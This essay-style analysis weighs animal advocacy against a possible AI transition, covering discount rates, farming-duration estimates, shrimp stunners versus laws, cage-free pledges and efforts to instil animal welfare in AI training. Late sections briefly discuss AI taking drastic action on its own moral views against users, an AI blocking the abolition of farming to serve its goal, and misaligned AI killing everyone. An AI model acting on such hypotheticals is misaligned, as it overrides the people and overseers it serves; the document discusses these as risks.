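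The thousand years is an arbitrary choice. An easier thing to judge may be how likely the later state is to end in any one year, through a change of values, a new technology, a war or anything else. Call that chance r. The state survives one year with probability 1 − r and t years with probability (1 − r)^t, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rt). Each later year then counts in proportion to the chance that the state still exists, and adding up all the years gives

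L = ∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r, taking t from zero to infinity

If the yearly chance of ending is r, the expected duration is 1/r years, which is a hundred years if r is 1% and a thousand if r is 0.1%. The share before the transition is then T / (T + pm/r). With p = 10% and m = 1, the medium share is 60% if r is 1%, 13% if r is 0.1% and 1.5% if r is 0.01%.

The yearly chance of ending, r, limits how much very long futures count. Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years, and if farming that survived the transition were sure to last that long, a 10% chance of survival would shrink the medium interim share to about 0.00003%. But a state with a 0.1% chance of ending each year has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years, so the time beyond that adds almost nothing to L. Lock-in matters so much because it would push r close to zero.

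Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) uses the same device to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Critics object that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending the same sum on improving civilisation's chance of surviving the next thousand years. On his deliberately low estimate, the second option raises that chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in fifty trillion.

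He then supposes that "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the money worked, occur at a yearly rate r. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise where the old one had died out. He therefore multiplies the benefit t years from now by e^(−rt), the chance that no such event has happened by then.

If civilisation stays on Earth, the far-future option is better only if r is below about 1.2 in a hundred million a year, a very demanding condition. If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, r only has to be below about 1.35 in ten thousand a year. Less pessimistic inputs greatly relax the condition for staying on Earth. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and future life on Earth held a hundred times as much value as now, r could be as high as 0.6% a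 year.

Tarsney's r is the rate at which the difference a donor makes disappears, while the r in the interim share is the rate at which the suffering itself ends. Farming might last ten thousand years, while a particular law's effect on it might vanish within fifty because a later government would have passed the same law anyway or repealed it.

### What if the yearly chance is itself unknown?

Uncertainty about r makes long futures harder to dismiss. Suppose someone thinks the later state is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.001% chance of ending each year. They should average the durations these rates imply, which are 100 and 100,000 years. The expected duration is then about 50,000 years and the medium share is 0.3%. Averaging the rates instead gives about 0.5%, which wrongly suggests a duration of 200 years and a medium share of 43%.

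The reason, which Tarsney gives in a footnote, is that the longer a state has lasted, the more likely it is to be the durable kind. In the example, the fragile version would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years, so if farming were still going after that long, it would almost certainly be the version with the 0.001% rate. The effective yearly chance of ending therefore falls over time, toward the lowest rate anyone took seriously at the start. Assuming a constant rate limits how much the far future matters only for people who are confident that the rate isn't tiny.

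### Animals beyond Earth

The largest estimates of suffering after the transition come from futures in which people settle space and bring animals. Browning and Veit (2022), in *Longtermism and Animals*, argue that future animals deserve serious weight in thinking about the long-term future because of their expected number and the likelihood that they will suffer. Much of this depends on whether people keep eating animals, because a large future human population implies many farmed animals only if they do.

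One advocate has tried to estimate how many farmed animals are still to be slaughtered. In 2017 people slaughtered about 23 farmed vertebrates and 166 farmed invertebrates per person, or roughly 1,600 and 12,000 over a lifetime. The advocate multiplied the lifetime figures by the estimated number of future humans, then reduced the result to allow for farming shrinking or ending. This gives 2.6 × 10¹⁶ vertebrates still to be slaughtered if humanity never leaves Earth, and 2 × 10³⁵ if it settles the Milky Way.

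The Earth figure alone equals about 150,000 years of slaughter at the 2017 rate. If animals' lifespans and treatment stayed the same, the medium interim share would be about 0.01%. The galactic figure equals more than 10²⁴ years, so the interim share is effectively zero. Both figures depend on the advocate's guesses, such as a 30% chance that vertebrate farming on Earth continues at half its 2017 level per person, and a 5% chance that it continues at a tenth of that level across the galaxy.

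Some people plan to farm animals in space. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, designing space colonies in 1974, expected much of their protein to come from poultry and pork. More recently, a food competition run by NASA and the Canadian Space Agency gave awards to several insect-farming projects and one fish-farming project, and the European Space Agency has a project to send fish eggs to the Moon. These plans are for feeding small crews or first settlers, so they are weak evidence about what a mature civilisation would do with a planet.

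In Tarsney's version of space settlement, people spread in all directions at a steady speed, so the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. A constant yearly chance of ending, r, still keeps the total finite. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years gives 6/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r makes the total ten thousand times larger.

By his figures for speed and the density of stars, settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach about 90 stars in a thousand years and about 90,000 in ten thousand. If they set out at the transition, each star they reached held as many farmed animals as Earth does now, and r were 0.1%, the expected suffering after the transition would equal about 550,000 years of suffering at today's level, compared with 1,000 years if farming stayed on Earth.

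The usual reply is that such futures are very improbable, because a civilisation able to settle space would have better uses for matter and energy than stocking planets with animals. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and most of the population might be digital, with no need to eat. The advocate who made the slaughter estimates accepts that they depend heavily on how much of the population is digital, since digital beings would have little reason to raise animals.

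The reply is a good reason to think that animals will be a tiny part of any spacefaring population, but the interim share depends on how many animals there are compared with today. A few hundred stocked planets could be a negligible part of such a civilisation and still hold hundreds of times as many animals as Earth's farms. The reply settles the matter only if the chance of animals spreading is small enough to offset that scale. With 550,000 years at stake and a medium timeline, that chance would have to be under about one in 37,000.

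People's guesses here are far too imprecise to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. In the EA Forum's debate of March 2026, one participant put the chance that a rogue AI would allow biological animals to spread to other planets at 0.1% or perhaps much less. They thought a human-friendly AI was at least ten times as likely to do so, because people might want other planets to have life, and concluded that AI going well for people could make things worse for animals on average. The participant held this view tentatively, and it assumes that wild animals' lives are bad.

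Philosophers call an estimate like this Pascalian because it depends on very small chances of very large amounts. Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for people willing to always follow expected value, but on some plausible views the case depends heavily on such small probabilities. One test he describes is to ignore the most extreme outcomes, up to some small probability, and see whether the answer changes.

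The interim share depends on whether unlikely outcomes are counted. On the medium timeline, with a 10% chance of a thousand more years of farming on Earth and a separate 0.1% chance of the 550,000-year expansion, the expected later amount is about 650 years and the interim share is 2%. Leaving out the worst 0.1% of outcomes raises the share to 13%, and leaving out a little over 10% raises it to 100%. Most people would refuse to ignore a 10% chance of something terrible, and many would ignore a one-in-a-million chance, but there is no agreed cutoff between the two.

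### If some later lives are good

So far we have treated the period after the transition as containing either suffering or nothing. It might also contain animals whose lives are good on balance, either on farms where decent treatment costs almost nothing or in the wild, if people learn to improve conditions there. Whether this changes the interim share depends on whether good lives can make up for bad ones.

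If we count only suffering, good lives don't affect the result, and the medium share stays at 13%. If we subtract good lives from bad ones, the share depends on the chance of a good future. Suppose that, besides the 10% chance of a thousand bad years, there is a 5% chance of a thousand years that are as good as today's farm lives are bad. The net later amount is then 100 − 50 = 50 years, and the interim share rises to 23%. If the chance of the good future is also 10%, the two cancel and the share is 100%. If it is 12%, the net later amount is negative and the formula gives a meaningless −300%.

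Once good lives count, it is clearer to list the amounts separately. Here they are 15 years of suffering before the transition, an expected 100 years of suffering after it, and 100 or more years' worth of good lives. A single net total also makes it hard to see how much depends on which future arrives. When the good and bad futures are equally likely, the expected net amount after the transition is zero, yet moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one improves that amount by the equivalent of 20 years of today's suffering. That is more than all the suffering before the transition on the medium timeline.

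Tarsney leaves animals out of his figures, assuming that their total welfare on Earth would be about the same with or without a civilisation. He notes that one could argue for an adjustment in either direction. For wild animals, the direction depends on whether their lives are good or bad on balance. In a world that ends farming and keeps its forests, all the net suffering is in the past if wild animals' lives are good, and nearly all of it is still to come if they are bad.

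## How much is work that helps animals now worth if a transition may cut it short?

A possible transition reduces the value of slow work more than that of quick work, but slow work can still be worth more than a simple cutoff date implies. The illustrative chances used earlier were 40% for a transition in 2031, 35% for 2041 and 25% for 2061. With those chances, a machine that stuns shrimps before slaughter and starts running within two years would give about 7.4 years of benefit on average. A law that takes twelve years to come into force would give about 6.8, even though it would achieve nothing if the transition came in 2031.

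### Counting only what comes before

Vaintrob and West also ask for a concrete reason to expect present advocacy to have effects after the transition. Without one, a charity should count what a reform does before the transition and value its later effects at close to zero. If McDonald's would keep its cage-free pledge for only ten years, a charity should credit the campaign with ten years of better housing for hens.

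Since nobody knows the date, they turn the rule into a yearly reduction in a reform's expected value, to allow for the chance that the world has changed enough to make the reform irrelevant. Their simple version uses 10% a year, and a cruder one ignores any benefits more than ten years away. They suggest that a commissioned forecast could supply a better rate.

A reform that starts today and would otherwise last forever is worth about nine and a half years of benefit under a 10% yearly loss, close to the ten years it gets under the cutoff. But a reform that starts in twelve years keeps 28% of that value under the yearly loss (0.9¹² = 0.28) and none under the cutoff. The cutoff is therefore a fair shortcut for valuing quick work, but a poor one for comparing it with slow work.

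Harris's call for quick results, in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, rests on the same rule. He argues that anyone who thinks people can't predict the course of AI, or can't influence it, should drop legislative and institutional work that may take years to have an effect. He recommends corporate campaigns for immediate reforms or, perhaps better, cooperation with producers who can change their own methods. Vaintrob and West feel fairly strongly that charities should discount in this way, but they aren't sure how much it would change the charities' priorities.

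### What the rule does to an estimate from Poland

Their main example is an estimate that Anima International commissioned in 2024 of what its Polish programmes achieve per dollar. The hard part was deciding how many years a cage-free pledge goes on helping hens. For each future year, the researcher multiplied two numbers and then added up the results:

years of impact = sum of (cage-free share with the campaign − cage-free share without it) × chance that the pledges still matter

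The share of hens that would be cage-free without the campaign rises over time, mostly because the European Union might ban cages anyway. People the researcher asked expected such a ban to take effect around 2055, so a pledge due in 2025 would get hens out of cages roughly 30 years sooner. To allow for disasters, cultivated meat and other surprises, the researcher assumes that the chance that pledges still matter falls by 1.5% a year until 2049 and by 2.5% a year for the next century. The total came to 26 years.

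At those rates, pledges have an even chance of still mattering after about 37 years (0.985²⁵ × 0.975¹² ≈ 0.5). Vaintrob and West redrew the curve to allow for AI and got a median of nine years, though they called their version oversimplified and didn't strongly endorse it. A constant 10% yearly loss would reach one half after 6.6 years. A median of nine years implies an average loss of about 7.4% a year, so their curve must fall by less than 10% a year for at least part of that time.

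The gap between 37 and nine years comes from different views about AI rather than about hens. The original rates rest partly on forecasts that people will slaughter about as many chickens for meat in 2052 as they do now, and that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out before 2100. Few people who expect a transition by 2041 would accept either forecast.

The fall in the median also overstates the fall in value. Suppose a pledge that takes effect now would put hens 30 years ahead if nothing disrupted it. The table shows how much of that lead remains at each rate of loss.

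| Yearly loss | Median life of a pledge | Years of benefit left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, then 2.5% | 37 years | 24 |
| 7.4% | 9 years | 12 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 9 |

Cutting the median by three-quarters cuts the benefit by about half. The original estimate already put the expected end of the lead around 2055, so it included little benefit from the distant years that the new curve removes.

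Halving the cage-free figure could still change which programme looks best. The estimate gave future cage-free work about 62 animal-years improved per dollar, against 55 for helping residents to block new chicken and pig farms. At the 7.4% rate, the cage-free figure drops to about 30, but the farm-blocking figure hardly changes, because the estimate assumes that other farms replace a blocked one after about a year on average.

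But that average is weak. It combines a 45% chance that the market fills the gap in a month, a 50% chance that it takes a year and a 5% chance that it takes ten years. The researcher later described such figures as guesses and asked people not to take them seriously. The average also leaves out how existing farms respond. When one farm doesn't open, the price of chicken rises a little and other producers raise more birds. An estimate of how buyers and sellers react to price suggests that total output falls by only about 24% of what the blocked farm would have produced. Multiplying 55 by 0.24 gives 13, which puts cage-free work ahead again. The two figures also measure different things, since one counts hens that live without cages and the other counts animals that farmers never raise.

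Even without accounting for AI, future work looked less productive than past work. Anima International reported that each dollar spent on its past work in Poland had improved 1,947 days of animal experience, measured in suffering-adjusted days, which weight time by species and severity of pain. The same estimate gives 540 for future cage-free work, partly because early campaigners worked for little or no pay. Applying the 7.4% rate reduces that to about 260. If the nine-year curve seems right, a donor deciding today should start from roughly that figure.

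### How quickly each kind of work reaches an animal

Installing machines is the quickest way to help animals because each machine helps as soon as it runs. A slaughterhouse can install equipment that makes birds unconscious with gas, a hatchery can install a scanner that identifies male chicks in the egg so that it doesn't have to kill them after hatching, and a shrimp producer can install an electric stunner. A few hatcheries and slaughterhouses also handle animals for many farms, so one installation affects far more animals than a change to a single barn.

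The Shrimp Welfare Project has reported that delivering a stunner and getting it working takes six to eight months once a producer has agreed. One advocate added a year between the donation and the agreement, for a total of about 1.58 years, and counted ten years of benefit from each stunner. A donor who ignores everything after the fifth year can count 3.42 of those ten years, or 34% of the value, and a donor with a ten-year cutoff can count 8.42 years, or 84%. The advocate had recommended several charities that work on invertebrates, but would keep recommending only this one under either cutoff, because the others depend on research that would probably take much longer to help animals.

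Persuading people to eat less meat works more slowly, because farmers still slaughter the animals they have already bred. A campaign that lowers demand for beef in the last year and a half before the transition might therefore spare no cattle from slaughter. It could reduce the number of animal-years spent on farms sooner, since a farmer who breeds fewer cows now has fewer calves nine months later.

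The chicken industry can't adjust to a drop in demand within the few weeks that a broiler lives, though it probably adjusts faster than the beef industry. Breeding companies cross purebred lines over four generations to produce the birds that people eat, and the parents of those birds live for about 16 months. After a sudden drop in demand, the breeding flocks would keep producing chicks until their owners retired the older hens early.

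Changes to housing and breeds take longer still. A cage-free egg supply needs new or converted barns, which take months or years to build. Producers sometimes start before customers commit, because they can see where the market is going. A pledge then takes effect quickly but may have made little difference, while a pledge that surprises producers probably changes more but doesn't help hens until the barns are ready. Slower-growing chickens take even longer, because breeding companies must first expand the great-grandparent flock, then the grandparents, then the parents.

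Companies often set themselves deadlines longer than any construction project would take. Aldi Poland finished switching to cage-free eggs by spring 2026, ten years after it promised to, according to the *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026). Polomarket, a medium-sized Polish retailer, stopped selling fresh eggs from caged hens, which affects about 64,000 hens a year. Poultry World's *Poland lagging in cage-free hen commitments* (2024) reported that companies in Poland were behind those in western Europe a year before many cage-free deadlines. The April 2026 update also mentioned companies withdrawing from the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge that covers broilers, so some slow reforms can fail well before any transition.

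A cage-free campaign can therefore be quick or slow, depending on which company it presses. Getting a company to keep a promise that is already due helps hens almost at once. If the barns exist and the change lasts until the transition, the expected benefit is 16 years, weighting the short, medium and long scenarios at 40%, 35% and 25%. A new pledge that takes ten years, as Aldi's did, gives nothing in the short scenario, five years in the medium and 25 in the long, a weighted average of eight. Enforcement is worth twice as much per hen, before accounting for its cost or whether the company would have complied anyway.

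Laws usually take a long time to help animals, because advocates have to win the vote and legislators then give farmers time to adapt. Some legal work is much faster, such as winning a court order against an illegal practice or stopping a harmful bill. Cultivated meat is slower than nearly all of these, because factories would have to grow from almost nothing to a size that lowers demand for ordinary meat, and farmers would then have to cut their herds.

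Research is the hardest kind of work to value, because nobody knows in advance what it will find. A rough estimate finished in a month can redirect a campaign, while an academic programme may take years to produce anything an advocate can use. Short timelines favour the rough estimate and, more generally, using what advocates already know over looking for something better.

### When a smaller lasting gain beats a larger short one

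A reform that starts soon may also end soon, so how long it lasts matters as well as how quickly it begins. West compared a project that spares five animals a year for ten years with one that spares four a year indefinitely. If farming ends in ten years, the first spares 50 animals and the second spares 40. If farming lasts another twenty years, the first spares 50 and the second spares 80. They spare the same number if farming lasts another 12.5 years.

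In the short scenario, which is the most likely at 40%, the five-a-year project spares 25 animals and the second project spares 20. But on average across the three scenarios, the first project spares 40 animals and the second spares 64, because a project with lasting effects spares many more animals if the transition comes late. A donor who planned only for 2031, the most likely date, would choose the project that does less good in expectation.

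West used the comparison to defend work that delays new farms. If farming has ten years left and a new farm takes five years to build, a five-year delay means the farm never holds an animal. But a critic pointed out that the delay prevents five years of farming whether the industry ends in ten years or in twenty. Short timelines therefore make the delay more valuable only relative to competing work whose benefits come later, because that work has less time to produce them.

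### A stunner compared with a law

The stunner starts after 1.58 years and lasts for ten. With a transition in 2031 it runs for 3.4 years before the cutoff, and with a transition in 2041 or 2061 it runs for its full ten. Suppose a law comes into force after twelve years and stays in force until the transition. It gives zero, 3 and 23 years of effect in the three scenarios. The averages are

stunner: (0.40 × 3.4) + (0.35 × 10) + (0.25 × 10) = 7.4 years

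law: (0.40 × 0) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 23) = 6.8 years

About 85% of the law's value comes from the long scenario, so the comparison depends heavily on how likely a late transition is. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the transition date. It uses the rough weights given earlier for the Metaculus forecast (75%, 15% and 10%) and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (15%, 25% and 60%), as well as three simple discounting rules. The calculations with yearly losses assume the law has no end date of its own.

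| View of the transition | Stunner | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Metaculus weights | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Expert panel weights | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| 10% yearly loss | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 3% yearly loss | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Flat ten-year cutoff | 8.4 | 0 |

The advocate who worked out the stunner figures defends a yearly loss of 3%, which implies an expected 33 years of effect for a reform that starts now. The advocate thinks AI will probably take about 20 years to automate all remote work and doesn't want to ignore what happens after that. At 3% the law gives nearly three times as many years as the stunner, and at 10% the stunner gives about twice as many as the law. The two are equal at about 6.6%, slightly below the rate that corresponds to the nine-year median.

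A year of a law and a year of a stunner may differ greatly in how many animals they affect and how much they help each one. A full comparison would count the shrimps a stunner treats instead of the years it runs. The table isolates the effect of time and shows how much more good the law must do per year to make up for its delay. At the Metaculus weights, the law must do about 1.8 times as much good per year as the stunner, and at a flat cutoff, no yearly benefit is large enough.

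The calculation also assumes that the law passes and that it wouldn't have passed otherwise. If advocates have an even chance of winning, the law's 6.8 years fall to 3.4. For laws that pass narrowly, the 40-point effect that Groff found in American referendums suggests counting only 40% of the 6.8 years, or 2.7, since some losing measures became law later and some winning ones didn't last. The stunner also needs a correction, because some shrimp farmers would eventually have bought one without help.

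### Why short timelines may not settle the matter

In March 2026 one advocate, who had also moved towards quicker work because of AI, argued that the case for it is less simple than it looks. The advocate thought that few people put the chance of no very significant change in the next ten years below 10%. Even a small chance of success can justify slow work if it would do enough good. The advocate said that slow work should still be preferred if it does more than five times as much good in expectation. That threshold is right if the slow project has a 20% chance of lasting long enough to succeed and the quick one is certain to succeed. If the slow project's chance is 10%, the threshold is ten times, or lower if the quick project is also at risk.

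The advocate also argued that long plans were fragile before anyone worried about AI. Work on wild animals may need steady funding, stable politics, democratic institutions and governments willing to act on environmental advice, all for fifteen years or more. Suppose a plan needs five such conditions, and each has a 98% chance of holding in any given year. The chance that all five hold throughout is 82% for a two-year plan and 22% for a fifteen-year plan. Even before counting any risk from AI, the shorter plan is nearly four times as likely to have the conditions it needs.

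A 10% yearly chance of a transition lowers those figures to 66% and 4.5%, so the quick plan becomes about fifteen times as likely to have the time it needs. That advantage is about four times larger than it would be without AI, which matches the advocate's own guess that AI raises the value of quick work relative to medium-term work by a factor of perhaps three or four. AI wouldn't change the choice of a donor who already preferred shrimp stunners, or of one who thought wild animal research was fifty times more valuable. It matters most to donors who saw the two as close, or who thought the slower option was only a few times better.

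The advocate assumed that AI is at most 90% likely to change everything relevant to animals within 20 years. The advocate accepts that anyone more confident than that can dismiss most work with a fifteen-year horizon on the discount alone. Someone who takes the latest AI Futures dates at face value, and expects farms to change quickly afterwards, may be that confident. Even the stunner loses most of its value on such dates, because it would run for only about 1.4 years if farms change at the end of 2029.

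A small amount of slow work could also keep choices open. Wild Animal Initiative supports scientists who study the welfare of wild animals, a field with few other funders. If its money ran out, the researchers would move to other subjects, and a donor who learned in 2035 that the transition was still far away might find nobody left to fund. The advocate thought this would be a serious loss even if the field's methods had only a 10% chance of staying relevant for the next twenty years. The advocate also worried about counting the same benefit twice, since an estimate of the field's expected value may already include that 10%. The extra value comes from being able to expand the field later, once more is known about the date of the transition, and a small grant that keeps the field going may be enough to preserve that option.

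Quick work has two other advantages that have little to do with the transition. Advocates see results sooner and can correct mistakes. Also, most funders don't yet choose projects mainly for speed, so good quick projects may still lack money.

### Are the later effects really worth nothing?

Bollard objected to valuing a reform's later effects at close to zero, because he thought the futures in which a cage-free pledge still matters were too likely to ignore. How much the rule leaves out depends on how likely a pledge is to survive the transition and how long it matters afterward.

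Suppose a pledge already in force is expected to help hens for 16 years before the transition, and for another 20 if it survives. Four of Bollard's six futures involve radical change, and the pledge still matters in one of those four. If the four were equally likely, the pledge would have a 25% chance of surviving, which would add five expected years, or about 31%. Dickens's figures imply a chance of at most about 6%, which would add at most about 1.2 years, or 8%. Ignoring the years after the transition is therefore a serious error on Bollard's view but a small one on Dickens's.

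A pledge can also survive but make no difference, if richer customers would have led companies to switch anyway or if advocates who had invested in AI companies paid farmers to convert. If the chance of this were 50%, Bollard's five extra years would fall to two and a half, and Dickens's 1.2 to 0.6.

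## Can work done now change what happens to animals after the transition?

Work done now can probably influence how AI companies train their systems, but nobody has shown that this influence would carry over to the later systems that matter most for animals. In Michael Dickens's cost-effectiveness model, work on making AI considerate of animals does slightly better than general work on AI alignment, but the advantage disappears if one guessed input changes. If the transition would end the conditions animals live in now, each year of pause in AI development would prolong those conditions by about a year. The pause could still be worthwhile if it even slightly reduced the chance of a very long bad future.

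### Teaching AI to consider animals

The most direct route is to get AI companies to build concern for animals into their systems. For this to work, a company has to adopt the change, training has to alter what the system does as well as what it says, and the change has to carry over into later, far more powerful systems. Those systems' values then have to affect how animals live and be good for animals. If each of these five steps independently had a 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

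Companies shape a model's values in stages, as Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* (2026) explains. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives it knowledge and associations. Later, in post-training, it attempts tasks and the company rewards good attempts. Moral answers can't be marked simply right or wrong, as maths answers can, so another AI scores them against a written document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document Claude's constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

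Claude's constitution and the Model Spec contain little about animals. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), notes that the constitution lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among many values for the model to weigh. He doubts that an AI trained this way would ban factory farming against its users' wishes. He also isn't sure that anyone should want it to, since an AI that takes drastic action on its own moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were slightly wrong. The Model Spec gives arguing for animal welfare in an "overly moralistic tone" as an example of what ChatGPT shouldn't do. Anima International wants other companies to move towards Anthropic's approach. A model that always gives way to its user won't protect third parties, including animals.

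AI companies seem fairly willing to consider animal welfare. Dickens, who reviewed the field in 2025, heard from people at these companies that it isn't too difficult to get a company to pay attention to animals. He reported that one leading company already used an animal welfare benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Anima International also led a successful push to get animal welfare into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though EU bodies still have to decide what companies must do about it. Companies may not be as willing to make changes that cost them money. For example, customers would probably object to a model that refused to tell them how to cook veal.

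There is some evidence that training can change a model's answers. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on artificial documents that showed concern for animals, and another on artificial documents about urban density. After both copies were further trained to follow instructions, the first scored 55.7% on the Animal Harm Benchmark and the second 44.8%. The first copy also showed more compassion towards people, and its scores on safety and capability tests didn't change significantly. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the benchmark grades only what a model writes, so the result doesn't show how a powerful system would act. Version 2.0 of the benchmark also has only 26 questions, including whether fish feel pain.

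Dickens expects the next step to fail because he doesn't think present training methods will keep working on superintelligent AI. If those methods stop working, they will fail for people as well as animals, because the likely result is an AI that follows nobody's wishes.

How much AI values matter also depends on who makes the decisions. AI values matter little if AI remains a tool. Anima International estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about eight months, so people could soon choose a capable model and remove any values they disliked. Values matter more if a few companies' models advise the people in charge, and they matter most if AI makes the decisions itself.

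*AI and animal welfare: am I missing something?* raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI companies' systems carry out human preferences, and people on the whole want cheap meat and research on animals, so the companies haven't overlooked animals. Anima International partly answers this by looking for goals that advocates share with everyone else. Preventing cruelty is popular with AI researchers and the public, but veganism isn't, so a benchmark that tests for cruelty has a better chance of influencing a company. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* similarly suggests asking only that AI seriously consider whether animals matter morally. Many people could accept such a mild request, but it might change very little.

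### How good intentions could backfire

Vaintrob and West think animal-friendly values in AI are probably good, but less obviously good than most advocates assume. If animal farming would otherwise end because it was no longer profitable, an AI with strong but unwise concern for farmed animals might keep it going in some form, even though nobody needed it. A reader of their review suggested a more extreme version, in which an AI with the goal of reducing the suffering of farmed animals blocks the abolition of farming because it can't pursue that goal without farmed animals.

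Dickens replied that an AI capable of misunderstanding its goal so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. That reply addresses crude misreadings, but not a rule that the AI understands perfectly and that turns out to be bad, such as West's example of a strict ban on changing animals' genes.

Advocacy could also backfire in other ways that don't involve a misreading. AI might help people reason better about morality, and fixed values that advocates had installed earlier could disrupt that process and leave animals worse off. Animals might also take forms so strange, such as cyborgs, that applying present ideas of welfare would harm them. Vaintrob and West also see some chance that teaching AI to care about animals would make an AI takeover more likely, though they hadn't thought about this much.

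The usual remedy is to teach AI broad values and let it work out the specific actions. But *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* argues that nobody knows where to draw the line between the two, and that training compresses and distorts whatever people try to teach. The post therefore recommends looking for the smallest set of values that would reliably lead to a good future for animals, since fewer and more general values are more likely to be preserved in training.

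### Preventing bad lock-ins and keeping people ready

Vaintrob and West would put extra research into finding decisions that are about to become very hard to reverse. Advocates would have to notice such a decision in time, know which outcome was better for animals, and win. They wouldn't have to make the result last themselves, because the people pushing for the bad rule would already be trying to make the decision permanent.

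Nobody who cares about animals would want a law that kept farms in business after people had stopped eating meat, and advocates would have reason to oppose it even if AI changed very little. An agreement about taking wildlife to other planets is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether wild animals' lives are good. Vaintrob and West knew of no concrete opportunity when they wrote, and they didn't recommend spending much money until someone found one.

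Advocates could also build up skills, contacts and savings now and decide later how to use them. One reader of their review suggested that a donor who expects AGI within about ten years should invest the money and give it away afterwards, when it will be clearer what helps. This works only if money and organised groups still have influence after the transition. If one AI or a handful of companies took control, even a well-prepared charity could do little.

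The field is small. *I spent 167 hours mapping the AIxAnimals ecosystem* identifies around 65 organisations, but it rates them on their influence over AI as well as their support for animals, so the count probably includes AI companies. Another observer estimated that at most a dozen people spent any part of their full-time work on what transformative AI would mean for animals. Nearly all of them worked on strategy, training and networking. The observer feared that the field would stall if it kept growing without projects for new recruits.

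### Would safe AI be good for animals anyway?

General work on AI alignment could help animals if an AI that serves people well also treats animals well. Dickens puts the chance of that at 70%, and he shows how he got there. He gives a 15% chance to each of four futures:

- Today's alignment methods, or extensions of them, turn out to work.
- Superintelligent AI takes a long time to arrive.
- People decide together not to build it.
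- Nothing dramatic happens, perhaps because his whole picture is wrong.

In the remaining 40%, misaligned AI kills everyone. The second and third futures, 30% together, would leave time for a deep solution to alignment. One example is an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Dickens gives a deep solution an 80% chance of being good for animals. He gives today's methods 50%, because he has no idea which way they would go. The 70% is the average over the futures in which somebody could solve alignment:

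(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / (30% + 15%) = 70%

His cost-effectiveness model, also from March 2026, uses the same 70% but for different reasons. An aligned AI might extend human compassion to animals, or it might reorganise the Earth to make full use of its resources and end wild animal suffering as a side effect. The model compares a dollar spent on alignment with a dollar spent on making an aligned AI good for animals. The second dollar matters only if somebody solves alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. The table gives 90% intervals for how much cheaper the animal problem is to solve than alignment and for how bad a bad outcome would be. For the cost of solving alignment, it gives the full range that Dickens allows, with three-quarters of the probability above about $32 billion.

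| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of solving alignment | $1 billion to $1 trillion | Guess, with no effect on the result |
| Chance that somebody solves alignment | 12% | Chance that total spending exceeds the cost |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 | Intuition |
| Field-building multiplier for animal work | 1 to 10 | Intuition |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals anyway | 70% | Compassion extended to animals, or an Earth reorganised without wild animal suffering |
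| Badness of a bad outcome, relative to the goodness of a good one | 0.01 to 0.1 | Assumes that a good future would be very good |

The field-building multiplier reflects the idea that early spending attracts more people and money to a new field. Alignment gets no multiplier because Dickens thinks it is already well known.

A short calculation comes close to his results. If the two intuitive ranges are both 90% intervals with the skewed shape that such estimates usually have, their averages are about 12 and 4. Then

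12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 = 1.7

The 0.30 is the chance that an aligned AI would not be good for animals by itself. Dickens reports the same 1.7, meaning that a dollar spent on the animal problem makes 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, after allowing for the chance that the progress is wasted. His 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 5.1.

The advantage over alignment work is larger when only animal welfare counts, because solving alignment helps animals only 70% of the time. Dividing 1.7 by 0.7 gives about 2.4, and avoiding the bad outcome adds a little more. Dickens reports 2.7, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9. This estimate leaves out alignment's benefits to people, so it understates the total value of alignment work.

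Whether animal work or alignment comes out ahead depends on the multiplier for extra spending. If animal work attracted no extra spending, the 2.7 ratio in its favor would fall by a factor of about four, and alignment would be 1.5 times as cost-effective for animals as animal work. Dickens points this out and regards the choice as a close call.

Other inputs could raise the result. He would personally put the chance of solving alignment at perhaps 20%, which raises the result from 1.7 to 2.9. His four futures allow for a chance as high as 45%, which would raise it to 6.5.

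Dickens is most uncertain about how bad the bad outcome would be. People might spread wild animals across the universe, and if those animals mostly suffered, the result could be far worse than an ordinary good future is good. He uses a value of 0.01 to 0.1 for how bad the bad outcome is relative to how good the good one is, but accepts that 100 would also be reasonable. At 100, an aligned AI would be bad for animals on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3), and general alignment work would be expected to harm them. The average turns negative once the bad outcome is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good (0.7 / 0.3).

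### Changing what people value

Advocacy now might also affect animals after the transition by changing people's values. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* argues that powerful people and AI systems who care about animals will make kinder choices whatever the world looks like, but acknowledges that advocates aren't yet good at getting them to care. If AI soon made most of the important decisions, targeting the companies and governments that shape its values would make more sense than targeting the general public.

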